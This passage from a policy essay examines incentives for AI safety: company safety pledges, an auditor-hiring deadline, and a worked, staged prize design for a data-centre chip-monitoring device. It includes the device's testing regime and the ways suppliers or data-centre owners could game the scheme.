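Companies have also accepted safety milestones without payment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, according to Time, it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that pausing would not help while its rivals carried on.

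The models support part of that argument, because in the example above a safe developer with an unsafe rival gets nothing. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and in a close race several companies could each believe another was ahead, so none would pause. *Racing to the Precipice* found that close races were the most dangerous kind when rivals knew one another's strength.

A promise can do more if breaking it is punished. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues modelled races in which developers chose whether to promise to work safely and were punished only if they broke that promise. In short races, this produced good outcomes without suppressing low-risk innovation. Anthropic could revise its promise without any such penalty.

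A deadline can cause different problems. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027. The dates are for carrying out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with the White House in September.

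A company can therefore meet the December deadline by hiring any auditor, however lenient. A lenient firm may be quicker to hire because it asks for less access to confidential systems. Finishing early earns nothing, so the companies are not racing one another, but a fixed date can still encourage corner-cutting. The Dole race had a fixed date too, but its inspectors could refuse an aircraft or postpone the start.

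The deadline may still be useful, because auditors need time to learn how a company works, and waiting for perfect standards could delay them for months. Hiring auditors first does little harm if their contracts require them to apply the January standards. But if the contracts fix a narrow set of questions in December, the companies will have met the milestone while making a good audit harder.

### A worked design for a chip-monitoring device

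Delaney's suggested target, a device that restricts a data centre to running finished models, is specific enough to use as a worked example. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less, so one approach is to limit the traffic between groups of chips. A device on the cables connecting them could do this and raise an alarm if someone tampered with it. The example below uses invented figures for a $200 million fund.

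To meet the standard, the device must stop or report at least 95% of hidden attempts to train a model above a stated size. It must slow permitted work by no more than 5%, rarely raise false alarms, and reveal nothing about users or the models' contents. Its price must stay below a set maximum. The sponsor publishes these requirements before anyone enters.

To test the devices, independent engineers buy them at random from the production line and make 181 hidden attempts to train a model. A device passes if it misses no more than four. One that stops 99% of attempts would pass about 96% of the time, while one that stops only 95% would pass less than 5% of the time. Each team gets at most two tries, with new attacks each time. The testers receive a fixed fee and lose part of it if someone later finds a flaw they should have caught, as Bova and colleagues recommend.

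**The payments.** The money arrives in stages.

| Stage | Condition | Payment | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A credible plan | $2 million each to eight teams | $16 million |
| Prototype | A short trial by a fixed date, with a report on what failed | $5 million each to six teams | $30 million |
| Full test | The whole standard | $10 million each to four suppliers | $40 million |
| Installation | Working devices in data centres | $1,000 a device, for up to 25,000 devices per supplier | $100 million |
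| Checking | Independent tests and bounties for flaws | Fees and rewards | $14 million |

The first payment is push funding, which lets small teams enter. A supplier that completes every stage earns $42 million, whether it finishes first or fourth. The sponsor should reserve two of the four places for suppliers that pass at least a year after the first supplier does. Otherwise, teams will race for the last place.

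A supplier receives $600 when it installs a device and another $400 two years later if nobody has found a serious flaw that the supplier failed to fix. A supplier that sells all 25,000 devices therefore has $10 million in delayed payments at risk.

That may be too little. Suppose a supplier could qualify six months sooner by skipping some of its own checks, and discounts later income by 10% a year. Receiving the last $35 million six months earlier is worth about $1.6 million, so skipping the checks is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the delayed $10 million by more than 16 percentage points. Delaying $800 per device would halve that threshold, but small suppliers would have to borrow more while they waited.

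The disclosure rule requires teams that accept prototype money to share their failed approaches with the other teams, under a confidentiality agreement. The sponsor publishes the standard and each device's overall results. Anyone who finds a way to defeat a device reports it privately, and suppliers get 90 days to fix it before the details can be made public. An independent body publishes the number and seriousness of unfixed flaws, so that neither the sponsor nor a supplier can hide a failing programme. Where governments use the devices to check on one another, their inspectors will also need to see the design, because a government is unlikely to trust a rival's device that it can't inspect.

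### Where contestants could game it

Suppliers will design their devices for the attacks they expect. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method that matched ordinary training in their experiments while exchanging 500 times less data, so a device that only measures traffic could miss it. Some newer training also looks much like ordinary use, because it consists largely of having a model generate answers and scoring them.

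The sponsor will therefore need to tighten the standard as training methods change, but suppliers need protection from late demands like those Harrison faced. The pneumococcal AMC protected suppliers by allowing its standard to be loosened but never tightened. Here the sponsor could apply a tougher standard only to new orders, and pay separately for updates to devices already installed.

A data-centre owner could install devices on some chips and train models on others, and the supplier would still be paid for each device. Only a reliable list of who owns which chips would prevent this, and a prize for the device will not produce one. The owner could also split a large training run into several that each fall below the size limit.

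Delaying payment also tempts suppliers to pay people who find flaws to keep quiet. A supplier with $10 million at stake could easily outbid a $1 million bounty. The sponsor could give finders half of any payment a supplier forfeits, but even $5 million is less than the supplier stands to lose. Having several independent groups search is safer, because the supplier would have to buy the silence of every group that found a flaw.

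Demand is the largest uncertainty. Poorer countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine before donors subsidised it, but few data-centre owners want a device that limits what they can do with their chips. Unless a law or treaty requires the devices, the sponsor might pay for excellent prototypes that very few data centres install.
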